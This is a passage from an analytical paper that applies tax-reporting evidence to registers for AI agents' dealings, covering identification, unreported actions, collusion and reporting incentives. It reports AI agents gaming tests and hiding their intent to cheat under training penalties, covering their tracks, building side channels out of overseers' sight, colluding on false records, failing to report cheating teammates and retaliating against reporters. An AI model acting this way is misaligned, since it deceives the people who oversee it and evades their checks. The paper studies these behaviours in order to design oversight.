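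### Should identification be compulsory?

The loss of privacy is a serious objection to agent identifiers. Even if an identifier contains no name, a record of where an agent went and when may reveal who uses the agent. Hackers could steal the list that links identifiers to people, or a government could demand it. Chan and colleagues (2025) warn that less anonymity could endanger people and discourage whistleblowers. Identifiers could also help attackers choose which agents to target.

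Compulsory identification could exclude people too. Those who run models on their own machines might have to switch to a hosting company or lose access to services. Someone whose identifier was stolen could be accused and lack the money or expertise to show what had happened. For reasons like these, Chan and colleagues (2024) recommended only limited trials, mainly for uses such as financial transactions and contacting people, and wanted services to remain open to agents without identifiers.

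The people with the most to hide are the least likely to comply with identification schemes. *FP-Agent* (2026) makes this point about Web Bot Auth, which doesn't work against browsing agents that don't identify themselves. Websites can instead try to recognise such agents by their technical fingerprints, but a fingerprint would at best identify the software, not its operator.

Counterparties can refuse unidentified agents or limit what they may do, which gives operators a reason to identify them. Many websites already refuse agents. In *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, Chen, Chen and Karray (2026) visited the 10,000 most popular websites as an ordinary browser and again with a label naming ChatGPT's agent, keeping everything else the same. With the label, they got the same page on 74% of sites, a different page on 5% and a refusal on 21%.

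Chen and colleagues also compared their imitation of a Claude agent with the real one, which can prove its identity because it connects from an address that Anthropic publishes. The real agent received 77% of the pages that the imitation had been refused. However, an unverified agent could usually avoid refusal by claiming to be a browser. Refusals therefore reward operators who can prove who they are, but they also reward agents that pretend to be people and penalise honest ones that can't prove their identity.

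Backup withholding avoids this problem by applying the same rule to everyone without a valid number. A supplier could likewise ask every buyer, human or agent, for a verified business identity before accepting a large order, and let anyone place small orders anonymously. Human buyers would have to identify themselves too, but a hotel spending $14,400 on bed linen normally gives its name anyway. The rule would do nothing about agents that break in, or about fake accounts like those in the UK test on sites that let anyone join.

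## Actions no one reports, and misconduct that moves there

Even if every agent carried a verified identifier, a register could use only the reports that someone is able to make. Some harmful acts have no witness outside the operator, or only witnesses who can't tell that anything is wrong. In other cases, the agent or its operator switches from visible misconduct to a less visible kind once reporting begins. This displacement can make a register look more successful than it is, because the reported kinds of misconduct do decline.

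Income always comes from somebody, so someone besides the taxpayer knows about it. A householder who pays a plumber in cash knows about the payment, though the law doesn't require her to report it. A lack of witnesses is a bigger problem with AI agents, because many of their actions involve no other party.

### Which actions have a witness

The table sorts five kinds of misconduct by whether a counterparty exists and whether it could recognise the harm.

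| What the agent does | Counterparty | Can it recognise the harm? | What a routine record would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sells a hotel room that doesn't exist | The guest | Yes, on arrival | A normal sale |
| Delivers booking software with a hidden security flaw | The client | Only if someone finds the flaw | Delivery and payment, both in order |
| Copies guests' passport details for an unrelated task | None | Guests would object, but they can't see it | Nothing |
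| Adds 50 cents to each of 40,000 bills | Each guest | Yes, but few will check | An overcharge, if the register also holds the agreed price |
| Buys a mailing list, a mail server and a web address resembling a bank's, to defraud the bank's customers | Each seller | No | Three ordinary sales |

Only the guest without a room is likely to complain. In the other four cases, the chain from noticing to proof usually breaks at the first or second link.

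Software is unusually easy to check, which *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* gives as a reason why agents do well at programming. A program can test the output, and errors surface quickly, but only if somebody thought to test for them. A flaw that passes every test may stay hidden until a thief uses it, perhaps years after the agent finished the job.

The overcharge brings in $20,000, far more than the $2,160 linen order missing from the hotel's log. But no guest has much reason to spend ten minutes disputing 50 cents. The only record of the copied passports is the operator's own.

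### How much of an agent's work reaches an outsider

Published figures allow only a rough estimate. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that almost half of the tool calls agents made through its public programming interface were for software engineering. (A tool call is a model's request to run a program or use a service.) Most of that work takes place in the operator's own files. About 0.8% of all the tool calls looked irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Anthropic later searched transcripts, mainly from training and tests, for break-ins, and about 1.9% of them showed signs of internet access.

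Neither percentage measures contact with outsiders. An agent can irreversibly delete a file without involving anyone else, and it can place an order with a seller and still be able to cancel it. Any estimate I drew from these figures would be a guess, but it seems plausible that a few per cent of actions involve outsiders.

Counterparties can report on a larger share of tasks than of actions. A hotel's agent might make 60 tool calls to buy linen, of which only five (8%) reach the supplier, but the supplier still has a record of the purchase. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* mentions four things that organisations already use agents for: processing documents, answering customers' queries, navigating knowledge bases and writing code. Only answering queries necessarily involves an outsider. If we assume the four are equally common, counterparties could report on about a quarter of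 tasks, compared with the 95% of income that third parties reported in Denmark.

Misconduct may be more common in that quarter than elsewhere, because an agent trying to get someone's money usually has to deal with that person. Reports could therefore cover more than a quarter of the harm, but they would miss some harm within the quarter, such as the lie about a rival's price.

### Moving to another line of the tax return

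When a tax authority starts to check one figure on a return, a taxpayer can correct that figure and change another. *Dodging the Taxman* (Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal, 2017) studies how Ecuadorian firms did this. In 2011 and 2012, Ecuador's tax authority added up the purchases that each firm's customers reported making from it, and supplemented this total with card, customs and bank records. It then emailed almost 8,000 notices to firms that had declared less revenue than these sources showed. The returns covered 2008 to 2010, so the firms' sales were already fixed and they could change only what they declared.

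Most firms ignored the notice, and between 11% and 19% filed an amended return, depending on the year. Firms that knew the authority's figure and raised their declared revenue added about 93 cents for each dollar of the gap. In the first round, when the notices gave no figure, firms added only 36 cents. But across all the rounds, firms that declared more revenue also declared 96 cents more in costs for each extra dollar. Carrillo and colleagues calculate that taxable profit rose by just 3.7 cents per dollar of the gap. The firms most often put the new costs under "Other Administrative Costs", which are hard to verify.

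Suppose a café takes in $600 a day but declares $500. Card reports then force it to declare the other $100 of revenue, and it declares $90 more in costs.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Declared revenue | $500 | $600 |
| Declared costs | $450 | $540 |
| Declared profit | $50 | $60 |
| Tax at 25% | $12.50 | $15.00 |

The revenue gap has fallen from $100 to zero, so matching finds nothing wrong. If the café's true costs are $450, its true profit is $150, and it still hides $90 of the $100 it hid before. But if its true costs were $540 all along, it hid only $10 before, and its return is now correct. The tax authority would have to audit the café to tell which is true.

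Some firms do have costs they haven't claimed. In Ecuador, 26% of returns declared lower costs than other parties had reported. Carrillo and colleagues suggest that auditors look for low profits relative to revenue, so a firm attracts less attention if it understates both revenue and costs. But they doubt that honest mistakes explain the amendments, because 28% of the notified firms had originally declared no revenue.

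American small businesses responded similarly to Form 1099-K, on which card processors and payment platforms have reported their payments to businesses since 2011. Slemrod, Collins and colleagues examined the tax returns of all American sole proprietors from 2004 to 2012 in *Does credit-card information reporting improve small-business tax compliance?* (2017). They found no clear jump in total declared receipts when this reporting began.

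The effect appeared in the roughly one-tenth of businesses receiving the form that declared receipts within 5% of the amount on it. Nail salons were the most common of these businesses, and their customers often pay cash, so the card payments were probably not all they earned. Slemrod and colleagues compared the group with businesses whose forms covered less than half of their declared receipts. Relative to earlier trends, businesses that matched the form exactly declared 20.3% more receipts in 2011 and 16.7% more expenses. The study's conclusion gives these increases as 24% and 13%. Either way, expenses offset much of the added revenue, and any change in net income was hard to detect. Only "other expenses" grew as a share of total expenses.

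The form did bring new people into the tax system. Slemrod and colleagues estimate that 30% of the businesses that matched the form exactly filed a business return because of it. Some of the added expenses, such as commissions, may also be real. But the data can't show whether businesses started asking customers to pay in cash, which would be another kind of displacement.

The United States has since narrowed its reporting rules. A 2021 law had lowered the threshold for payment platforms, but a 2025 law retroactively restored the old one. A platform now has to file Form 1099-K only if a seller receives more than $20,000 in more than 200 transactions (IRS, 2025). A seller who makes exactly 200 sales of $500 can therefore receive $100,000 that the platform doesn't have to report. The 2025 law also raised the general threshold for business payments from $600 to $2,000 for payments made after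 2025, and the threshold will rise with inflation after 2026 (Federal Register). Under the old threshold, the restaurant would have had to report the plumber's single $1,500 job.

These changes reduce paperwork, but they also make it easier to stay below the limit, especially for an agent that can split its sales among several platforms with almost no effort.

### Moving the money somewhere else

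Taxpayers can also move the activity itself. In January 2019, the Danish tax authority ordered all Danish cryptocurrency exchanges to hand over their customers' transactions. Foreign exchanges did not have to report. *Enforcing Taxes on Cryptocurrencies* (Boas and Barake, 2024, revised August 2026) compared investors who had used Danish exchanges with those who had used only foreign ones.

Reporting modestly increased what people declared. By 2020, the gains declared by users of Danish exchanges had risen, relative to the other group, by 104% of their 2017 level. Because they had declared so little in 2017, this increase was only 10.6 million kroner, or about 26.5% of the gains they probably made. The 26.5% estimate assumes that without reporting, they would have kept declaring 11.2% of their gains.

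Boas and Barake measured displacement using bank transfers to and from foreign exchanges. They focused on 835 investors who had used both Danish and foreign exchanges before 2019. Relative to people who had used only foreign exchanges, these investors became 5 percentage points more likely to make such a transfer in a given quarter. The increase equaled 32.7% of their earlier activity on Danish exchanges. Other investors had no foreign account ready and may have moved less. If none of them moved, the increase would equal 3.7% of all activity on Danish exchanges.

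Activity on foreign exchanges fell in both groups after the boom of 2017 and early 2018, but much less among investors whose Danish exchange had begun to report, so the move abroad was only relative. Those investors reacted within about six months, whereas the rise in declared gains took until 2020 to become statistically significant, so people who wanted to stay hidden seem to have acted first.

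Most evaders did not need to move their trades elsewhere. More than 90% of people who sold cryptocurrency on Danish exchanges declared neither a gain nor a loss in any year from 2017 to 2021. Perhaps they did not expect the tax authority to use the exchanges' reports, since it did not request the 2019–2021 data until 2022. More than 75 countries have committed to exchange information on cryptocurrency from 2027, which should make foreign exchanges less attractive for evasion. But about a fifth of Danish transactions took place without a central exchange, so there may be no company to report them.

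Bank account reporting suggests that international reporting can work. More than 100 countries now send each other information about accounts foreigners hold in their banks. In *The Compliance Effects of Automatic Information Exchange* (2024), Boas, Johannesen and colleagues matched 300,000 of these reports to Danish tax records. Danes began to bring money home from tax havens in 2013, when the plan gained international backing, and the wealth on their tax returns rose by the same amount. The number who declared foreign financial income roughly tripled when the exchange began. The full paper, *Taxing Capital in a Globalized World* (2024), estimates that the exchange closed about 70% of Denmark's offshore tax gap.

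Records leaked from a bank on the Isle of Man are less encouraging. Bomare and Collin (2025), in *When Bankers Become Informants*, studied about 4,500 of its customers. Other firms, such as those that managed clients' investments, rather than the bank, had the duty to report 81% of the wealth that belonged to residents of participating countries. Such a firm may have only a few owners, and its third-party reports can then amount to self-reporting. The bank seems to have reported about half of the remaining 19%, or just under 10% of the total, though other firms may have reported some of the rest.

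Exemptions in the rules explain much of what the bank left out. It reported close to 100% of accounts in a person's own name. Wealth held through companies was harder to see, partly because the rules exempted some active businesses and some older company accounts with balances under $250,000.

Some customers closed their accounts before the reports began. Companies whose owners lived in participating countries were around 10% more likely than others to close their accounts after a country announced an agreement. Bomare and Collin can't trace the money, so some of these owners may have taken it home and declared it, as the Danes did. Others probably bought property, which the exchange did not cover. *Will we ever be able to track offshore wealth?* (Bomare and Le Guern Herry, 2022) estimates that the rules pushed £16 billion to £19 billion into British real estate, and that 24% to 27% of the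 money that left tax havens worldwide went into property. According to the Tax Justice Network, newer exchange frameworks include real estate.

The Danish and Isle of Man results are compatible. Reporting greatly reduced evasion in Denmark, while clients of one Isle of Man bank still had several legal and illegal ways around it. Managers of a register for agents should expect both effects, and would need to measure harm in areas that reports don't cover.

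### Would agents move their misconduct too?

Misconduct moves only if someone or something responds to the new rules. The simplest case is an operator that behaves like a taxpayer. If one marketplace reports agents' purchases and another doesn't, a hotel that wants to hide a purchase can send its agent to the second. The tax evidence applies fairly directly here, because a person or firm makes the choice.

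An agent might also avoid reports deliberately, without its operator's knowledge. It would need to know which dealings produce a report and have a goal that a report would hinder. The clearest evidence comes from the UK test, where the agent covered its tracks after a public challenge. But it was reacting to exposure, not to a reporting rule, and this was a single agent with some safeguards switched off.

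Training could produce the same pattern without any plan to avoid detection. Suppose a developer trains purchasing agents by trial and error, and each kind of behaviour becomes more or less common in proportion to the reward it earns. At first, 92% of purchases are honest and earn a reward of 10. In 4% the agent hides an order, and in another 4% it lies about a rival's price, each of which earns 12. Then suppliers start to report orders, which cuts the reward for hiding one to 5, but nobody reports the lies.

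| | Start | After 10 rounds | After 30 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies, without reporting | 4% | 17% | 48% |
| Lies, with reporting | 4% | 21% | 91% |
| All misconduct, without reporting | 8% | 35% | 95% |
| All misconduct, with reporting | 8% | 21% | 91% |

After 10 rounds, reporting has cut total misconduct by more than a third. After 30 rounds, it has barely reduced the total and almost doubled the number of lies. The numbers are invented, and a real developer would also train the agent not to lie. The agent in this example doesn't need to know that reports exist for its misconduct to shift toward lying.

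No experiment seems to have penalised agents during training based on reports from their counterparties. The closest evidence is from 2025, when OpenAI researchers described a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. When they penalised it during training for revealing in its written reasoning that it intended to cheat, it learned to hide the intention and kept cheating. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes how developers now rely heavily on training that rewards results a program can check, so the risk may be general.

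Researchers could separate the two explanations by telling some agents that a dealing will be reported and telling others that it won't. The two groups should behave differently if the agents avoid reports deliberately, but may lie equally often if training has pushed them towards unreported misconduct.

The remedies differ as well. Deliberately avoiding reports is harder for an operator or agent if the register chooses at random which kinds of dealing to collect reports on each month. Random choice helps less against selection in training if some kinds of misconduct never produce a report. To counter that selection, a developer could keep some reports out of training and use them only to check the finished model.

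US tax reporting rules mostly apply to particular activities, such as earning wages, so rich people can avoid them by choosing other activities. As another remedy, Blank and Glogower propose adding rules that apply to particular people. Once someone's taxable income passed a threshold such as $2 million, financial institutions would report the flows through that person's accounts. Similarly, once an operator's agents had spent a certain amount, their counterparties could report every dealing with them. The operator could not then escape reporting by switching from one kind of purchase to another, though it could still stay under the threshold by dividing its business among several companies.

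### What pooled reports can reveal

A register might reveal some of the unseen harms in the table by combining reports. Each counterparty sees a small part of what an agent does, but the combined reports may show a pattern. Ecuador's tax authority added up the purchases that many customers reported. No single customer knew a firm's revenue, but the combined records showed that 24% of returns declared too little.

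Pooling would work well for the 50-cent overcharge if the register held both the agreed price and the amount paid. If honest mistakes were equally likely to favour the hotel or the guest, the chance that 20 mistakes would all favour the hotel would be (1/2)²⁰, or about one in a million. Real billing errors may lean one way, so an investigator would have to compare the hotel with similar hotels. Even so, 40,000 identical overcharges would be hard to explain as accidents.

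It could also expose the lie about the $35 offer, but only if suppliers reported both what the agent had told them and every quote they had given the hotel. Even then, the comparison would fail if the supposed rival did not take part.

The fraud against the bank's customers is harder to detect. The register could link the mailing list, the mail server and the web address if all three sellers recorded the same operator. But many honest businesses buy similar things, so most of the operators it flagged would probably be innocent, as with mismatched orders. The web address would narrow the search, since few honest businesses want one that resembles a bank's.

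Pooling also makes the register's privacy problem worse, and an operator that used a different company for each purchase could still break the pattern.

Pooling reports would not reveal the copied passports, because no outsider reports them. It would reveal the hidden flaw only if several clients had already found flaws in software from the same agent. To find harms like these, someone has to inspect the operator's logs or the software itself. Carrillo and colleagues similarly conclude that tax authorities still depend on audits to check costs that no third party reports. Inspecting a random sample of operators, much as the Danish audits sampled taxpayers, would also show how much misconduct had moved to actions that no one reports to the register.

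## Collusion between an agent and its counterparty

Two records of the same event are useful only if the people who keep them don't agree to falsify both. The tax model's prediction that the nurse would declare her $57,000 in wages depends on there being no such agreement. But her hospital could report $40,000 and pay her the other $17,000 in cash. If she declared $40,000 too, her tax return would match the hospital's report, and the tax authority's computers wouldn't flag it.

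The nurse and the employer could both gain from colluding, since the nurse would save tax and might accept lower pay in return. *Why Can Modern Governments Tax So Much?* (Kleven, Kreiner and Saez, 2015) proposes a reason why large employers seldom collude in this way.

### Why large firms struggle to keep the secret

In their model, an employer and its workers decide together how much pay to report and share the tax they save. If they could all make a binding promise never to tell, they would report no pay at all. But firms can't enforce such a promise. A worker may fall out with the boss, a new hire may object to the arrangement, or someone may show an inspector the wrong file.

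Let q be the chance that any one insider reveals the true figures, and n the number of insiders. If they act independently, they all keep quiet with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, so the chance of exposure is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

| Insiders | Chance of exposure when q = 1% |
|---|---|
| 5 | 4.9% |
| 50 | 39.5% |
| 110 | 66.9% |
| 500 | 99.3% |

If the penalty is half the evaded tax, evasion stops being profitable once the chance of detection passes two-thirds, which in this example takes 110 insiders. A firm with several hundred workers may therefore report honestly even though fines are low and each worker is very unlikely to reveal evasion.

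The argument also depends on business records. The model assumes that an audit finds nothing without an insider's help and everything with it. A worker's word alone may not prove much, but a large firm needs payroll lists and accounts to operate, and many people use them. A family business can pay its staff from the till and write nothing down, so an insider has little to hand over. Kleven and colleagues show that the evasion Danish auditors found fell steeply as firms' employee numbers rose. They also describe how firms that want to evade can get round this problem, such as by buying cleaning services from small contractors who keep no proper books.

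A large firm can also limit how many people know about a false report. If each worker knows only about her own pay, the firm can hide the pay of a few people and report the rest correctly. With q at 1%, the same penalty and equal wages, it gains most by hiding the pay of 47 workers. That is 9% of the staff in a firm of 500, but less than 0.5% in a firm of 10,000. Kleven and colleagues compare this to illegal tax shelters that only a few accountants understand. So n should be the number of people who know about the false report and can prove it, regardless of the firm's size.

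Rewards for informers reduce the number of insiders who can keep tax evasion secret. Suppose the government pays an informer a share δ of the money it recovers. An insider keeps quiet only if her own part of the evasion is at least δ of the total. If there are more than 1/δ insiders, their parts can't all be that large, so at least one of them gains by informing. The IRS has offered 15% to 30% in large cases. At 15%, the model implies that a group of seven couldn't keep the secret. This estimate is optimistic because it leaves out what an informer may lose, such as her job.

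### Payrolls and invoices that agree but are false

Mexican employers under-reported wages on a large scale, even for workers they had registered. Kumler, Verhoogen and Frías (2023), in *Enlisting Employees in Improving Payroll-Tax Compliance*, compared the wages employers reported to the social security agency with the take-home pay workers reported in a household survey. They couldn't link individuals across the two sources, so they compared groups of similar workers. Under-reporting was less severe at larger workplaces, as the agency model predicts. Among men in 1990, pay in the survey was typically about twice the reported after-tax wage at workplaces with up to 10 employees, and still about 20% higher at workplaces with more than 250.

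Many workers had little reason to object, because more than 80% of retirees received the minimum pension. In a simulation by Kumler and colleagues, a man with a reported wage of 43 pesos a day got the same pension as one with 100 pesos. A 1997 reform introduced personal retirement accounts, which tied pensions more closely to reported wages and came with regular statements. A 25-year-old with a reported wage of 100 pesos would now get a pension worth about twice that of a 25-year-old with 43. Older workers could keep the previous terms, which were usually better for them.

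Reporting improved when workers had something to lose from a false report. By 2003 the ratio of survey pay to reported pay had fallen by about 8% more among men aged 45 or under than among older men. Kumler and colleagues can't tell whether workers had colluded before the reform or hadn't known what their employers reported, because the reform changed both their incentives and their information.

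Experimental evidence comes from Norway, where the tax authority fills in workers' returns from employers' reports. A worker can therefore take part in a fraud just by not correcting a wage figure that is too low. Underreporting wages can save the employer and worker money because the combined tax on an extra krone of wages was as high as 47% in 2014, while the tax on profits was 27%.

When Norway began requiring restaurants, hairdressers, beauticians and car repair shops to keep a list of everyone at work, the tax authority randomly chose 923 of 2,462 such firms in the Oslo region for unannounced visits. Inspectors compared the list with the people they found. Bjørneby, Alstadsæter and Telle (2018), in *Collusive Tax Evasion by Employers and Employees*, found that the chosen firms later reported 18% more in wages and 22% more employees than the others. Inspectors had visited only about half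 of the chosen firms, so the effect of a visit was probably larger than these figures. The effect was also larger in small firms.

A desk audit that compared the two reports would have found them in agreement. The Danish audits barely changed how much income people declared from employers and banks. There may have been little evasion to find, or the auditors may have been unable to find it. Bjørneby and colleagues point out that audits of that kind mostly can't detect undeclared work.

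Some of these workers were unwilling partners. Bjørneby and colleagues count a worker who accepts undeclared wages as colluding even when her only alternative is to leave the country. Such a worker may stay silent without receiving any of the gain.

Some firms in Ecuador did not need a willing partner because they bought receipts from "ghost firms", which sold them nothing else. The buyer deducted the fake purchase from its taxable income. *Ghosting the Tax Authority* (Carrillo, Donaldson and colleagues, 2023) studied 811 ghost firms that the tax authority had identified. In 2015, 4.7% of potential clients claimed at least one purchase from them, and these purchases made up 14% of the total value of those clients' claimed purchases. Many of the receipts were for just under $5,000, the amount above which firms had to pay through a bank.

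Larger firms were more likely to use ghost firms. This fits the version of the agency model in which few people know about the fraud, though it seems to contradict the model at first. An owner and an accountant may be enough to book a false invoice, even if the firm has 500 other employees.

The tax authority found many of the ghosts because they appeared as suppliers in other firms' records but declared little or no income themselves. Pursuing them was often pointless because the registered owner might be dead or a victim of identity theft, so the authority instead told more than 1,500 of their clients to remove the deductions. Many ignored it, but within three months the others had declared another $20.6 million in income tax. Someone who wanted a supplier's records to match an AI agent's false ones could likewise invent the supplier, and a new blockchain identity costs far less than a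 sham company. In that case, investigators would do better to pursue the agent's operator, who has an address and a bank account.

### How many witnesses are 500 copies?

Suppose the hotel's agent again orders an extra 60 sets of linen on Friday, which takes it over its spending limit. This time the supplier's sales agent agrees that both of them will leave the order off the record. Neither agent can spend a bribe, but if their developers trained them to complete tasks, both may get what they were trained to pursue. The hotel's agent gets the linen, and the supplier's agent makes a $2,160 sale. Because the order is missing from both records, the register shows no mismatch to investigate.

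Someone else at the supplier might reveal the order. The supplier may use other agents for invoices, stock and deliveries, and some of them would know about it. But if they all run on the same model, they may all make the same decision about reporting it. Suppose each worker, human or AI, would expose the order with probability q. If the 500 copies' decisions are perfectly correlated, the chance that any of them exposes it is still only q. At q = 1%, a supplier with 500 independent workers would face a 99.3% chance of exposure. Replacing 495 of them with copies would reduce that to about 5.9%, because the copies together would add only as much risk as one more person alongside the five who remain.

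Perfect correlation is an extreme case. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so two copies can respond differently to the same facts, and different instructions make their responses differ more. In the simulated town of Hyland-Wood and colleagues, every agent ran on a Grok model, and victims still reported the agents that attacked them. The researchers' instructions had turned one agent into the main offender. So copies don't automatically protect each other, at least when one harms another. The extra linen order is a harder case because none of the agents who know about it is a victim.

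Correlation between copies of a model matters less when q, the probability that the model reports misconduct, is high. If q is 95%, a single copy is enough. But the 5% of cases that go unreported may not be random. A dishonest operator could run the same model privately and try many versions of a proposal to find one that the model doesn't report. Someone who wants to bribe a hospital's payroll clerk can't practice on a perfect copy of the clerk first.

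### Do models report other models?

In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026) tested whether agents would report a teammate that cheated. They ran 420 teams of three agents, with the same model used throughout each team, and gave each agent a programming task. One of the five tests for each task contradicted the instructions, so an agent could pass all five only by cheating. In 140 teams, a scripted fourth member wrote in the team chat that it had cheated and that everyone cheated on such tests.

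About 30% of the agents in these teams mentioned the cheating in their final reports to the user, but the rate varied widely between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported it 93% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5.5 reported it 87% of the time, while the other five models together reported it only 6% of the time. One of the five, GPT-5.6 Sol, never opened the message because it submitted its work as soon as the tests passed. It therefore had nothing to report, and its silence doesn't show that it would protect a cheater.

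Suppose that agents working for five suppliers all see the hotel's agent cheat. If each had an independent 30% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 83%. If all five ran on one model, picked at random from the seven in the experiment, the chance would be about 48%, because the shared model would usually be one that rarely reports. This estimate assumes that the five models that report least often have the same reporting rate, and that copies of a model act somewhat independently. Stronger correlation between copies would lower the chance further.

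The Claude models never cheated on the tasks, while each of the other models cheated at least 77% of the time after the teammate's message. The agents that reported were mostly the ones that hadn't joined in. This is discouraging for a register, because an agent that has agreed to falsify a record is already taking part in the misconduct. But seven models are too few to show whether taking part makes an agent less likely to report.

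Ozer and colleagues told half of the teams that a human auditor read the chat, but this had little effect on reporting. In these teams, 31% of agents reported the cheat, compared with 29% in the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The teammate appeared only as "Agent 4", so this experiment can't show whether models treat copies of themselves differently. Ozer and colleagues cite research on a related bias, in which models that grade text tend to favour text written by the same model. An agent might be similarly lenient about a copy's conduct, but hiding a fraud is very different from grading an essay generously.

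### Coordination without an agreement

Pricing software can keep prices high even if nobody agrees to do so. Hadfield and Koh survey experiments in which independent AI agents repeatedly set prices and charged more than they would under competition. German petrol stations, where algorithmic pricing arrived in 2017, also provide evidence of this. One proposed explanation is that the agents explore too little while they learn, so they never discover that a lower price would earn them more. Forcing them to explore seems to bring prices down. In simulated financial markets, agents can also learn to avoid aggressive trades because of a few unlucky early losses.

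If this is right, the agents' behavior comes more from a shared mistake than from a shared plan. Their customers still pay too much, and the records of each sale are accurate. Other trades, including the linen trade, could go wrong in a similar way.

| | Example | Who could reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Both agents leave Friday's order off the record | Either agent or its operator |
| Tacit coordination | Two suppliers' pricing agents learn to keep linen at $41 without exchanging messages | Perhaps nobody, though an investigator could study the prices |
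| Shared error | Two copies of a model both record 400 sheets as 400 sets | Anyone who counts the linen |
| Failure to speak up | The supplier's agent learns that the $35 offer was invented, but completes the sale and says nothing | The supplier's agent |

The two records would match in all four cases, but the differences between the cases matter for enforcement. A fine or a reward might persuade someone to reveal an agreement, but it can't make an agent reveal an error it hasn't noticed.

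Ozer and colleagues' experiment mostly illustrates the last row. The agents had made no deal with the teammate and gained nothing from its cheating. Most of them read its message, yet in 131 of the 140 teams nobody posted in the chat. Their instructions told them not to discuss their tasks, which probably explains some of the silence. Two Claude Opus agents told the teammate to admit the cheating to its user.

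### Messages outside the record

Agents that want to agree on a false record need a way to communicate. Messages sent through the supplier's ordinary order system may survive as evidence, but a side channel would leave no trace of them in the register.

In OpenAI's tests, agents created a side channel without anyone telling them to. In May 2026, an agent that lacked a file it needed left a request for it on a service meant only to supply software. Other agents found the request and began leaving their own messages. By July, they had worked out how to direct messages to each other and settle conflicts over what to do.

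The agents used the channel to help each other with their tasks and had no counterparty's report to falsify, so this wasn't collusion as the term is used here. But OpenAI had designed the tests to run separately. Once an agent posted a finding, agents in other tests could use it, so ten successes might all come from one discovery.

Reports can lose their independence in the same way. Suppose the hotel's agent falsifies 1% of its orders. If suppliers' agents never confirm a false order, every order on which the two records agree is genuine. If they confirm half of the false orders, about 0.5% of matching orders are false, and comparing the records can reveal only the false orders that suppliers' agents didn't confirm. The register's operators would see fewer mismatches and might conclude that agents had become more honest.

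A single message can change how an agent behaves. In Ozer and colleagues' experiment, DeepSeek agents cheated 78% of the time when the scripted teammate said nothing. The rate rose to 98% after one message from a teammate that had cheated, and fell to 45% after one from a teammate that had reported the problem honestly. Some agents that cheated told the user they were following the team's practice. Models from different developers could therefore start out independent and become correlated once they communicate. Several models hardly changed, though, either because they never cheated or because they had usually cheated before the message arrived.

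Recording every message between agents would help if they had no other way to communicate, but OpenAI's agents found one, using a service that nobody had thought of as a means of communication. It would be safer to assume that agents from the same operator can communicate, and to give extra weight to evidence that neither party to a deal produced.

### Ways to break collusion

The most direct way to address correlated models is to require reporters to run on different models. The supplier could use one developer's model to sell linen and another's to record the sales. But by the agency formula, a two-thirds chance of exposure would require either 18 independent models that each report 6% of the time or one model that reports 67% of the time. Choosing or training a model that reports reliably would help more than adding models that rarely report.

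Models from different developers may also make the same mistakes. Ozer and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.7 to judge whether agents had described cheating as normal. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, the two models scored 0.52 with each other but only about 0.4 with a human coder. On whether an agent had reported its teammate, however, one of the models agreed with the human as closely as it did with the other model. The differences are small and there was only one human coder, but they are a reason not to treat the judgments of models from two developers as fully independent.

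People are more likely to have information that doesn't come from the agents. Sixty extra sets of linen have to be delivered somewhere, and the hotel's housekeeper can count them regardless of what the agents wrote down. But she may not report what she sees, as the Norwegian hairdressers and restaurants show, and she can't count a digital product. A person who only approves what an agent has written adds little, because the agent controls what that person sees.

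Leniency is meant to give colluders a reason to report each other. Competition authorities commonly waive the fine for the first member of a price-fixing cartel to confess. Kleven and colleagues consider a version for taxes in which the government forgives one informer and pays her a small share of what it recovers from the others. In theory, this would stop collusion even between two people.

Suppose that the hotel and the supplier each gain $1,000 by hiding orders. Each has a 4% chance of paying $1,500, so each expects to come out $940 ahead. If the supplier confesses first, it keeps its $1,000 and receives 10% of the hotel's $1,500, for a total of $1,150. The hotel has the same incentive, so neither can trust the other. But if confessing costs the supplier $300 in future business, it ends up with only $850, which is less than the $940 it expects from staying silent if it thinks the hotel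 will stay silent too. Kleven and colleagues reject the reward scheme as a practical solution for this reason. Informers may also face retaliation, as in Hyland-Wood and colleagues' town, where offending agents retaliated against those that had reported them.

Two copies of one model might be especially good at keeping quiet about a secret deal, because each can predict what the other will do. Hadfield and Koh describe theoretical work in which agents that can read each other's source code cooperate in a one-off dilemma where people would normally betray each other. Leniency may therefore work better on operators, who have fines to avoid and can't predict each other this way. An operator that finds a secret deal in its agent's logs would have a reason to report it before the other side does. Leniency can do little about pricing agents that never made a deal, because there is no evidence of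 one to report. It also gives operators a reason to accuse rivals falsely.

Random audits can uncover collusion even if nobody is willing to talk. An auditor could compare the register with the hotel's bank payments or the contents of its linen room, much as the Norwegian inspectors compared staff lists with the people present. Auditors could also pose as suppliers and offer to leave an order off the record, to see which agents accept the offer and which report it.

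They should be careful about what they reveal afterwards. In an experiment, Kawai and Nakabayashi (2023) showed some Japanese firms evidence of illegal bid-rigging. The firms' bids stopped looking suspicious, but the firms seem to have kept colluding and become better at hiding it.

Copies of a model can't be relied on to report each other, but their similarity makes them easier to audit, because a model that tends to accept secret deals will probably do so for many operators. Auditors can select each deal for inspection independently even if the agents' decisions are correlated, so the agency formula applies again, with q as the share of deals inspected. If auditors inspect 1% of all deals at random, they have a 99.3% chance of examining at least one of 500 secret ones. They would have to draw the sample from bank payments or deliveries, since secret deals aren't in the register, and they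 would still have to recognise a secret deal when they examined it.

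## Getting counterparties to report, and to report truthfully

Even without a secret deal with the hotel, a supplier may leave an order off the register because filing takes time and could annoy a good customer. It may also file a false report if that would hurt a competitor. Employers could be tempted in the same ways, but the tax system gives them strong reasons to report wages correctly.

### Why employers file

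The law requires employers to file, and the IRS fines those that don't. According to the IRS's *Information return penalties* page, the agency charges one penalty for each form that a payer files late or incorrectly, and another for each late or incorrect copy to the recipient. For forms due in 2027, each penalty is $60 if the delay is no more than 30 days. A hospital that was three weeks late with both the forms and the copies for 500 employees would owe $60,000. The penalties have an annual maximum, except for payers who intentionally disregard the rules.

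A business that fails to do required backup withholding may also have to pay the tax it should have withheld from a payee, according to The Tax Adviser's *Strategies for information return penalties and Form 945 assessments*. The restaurant that paid the plumber $5,000 without a valid taxpayer number could owe the $1,200 it failed to withhold.

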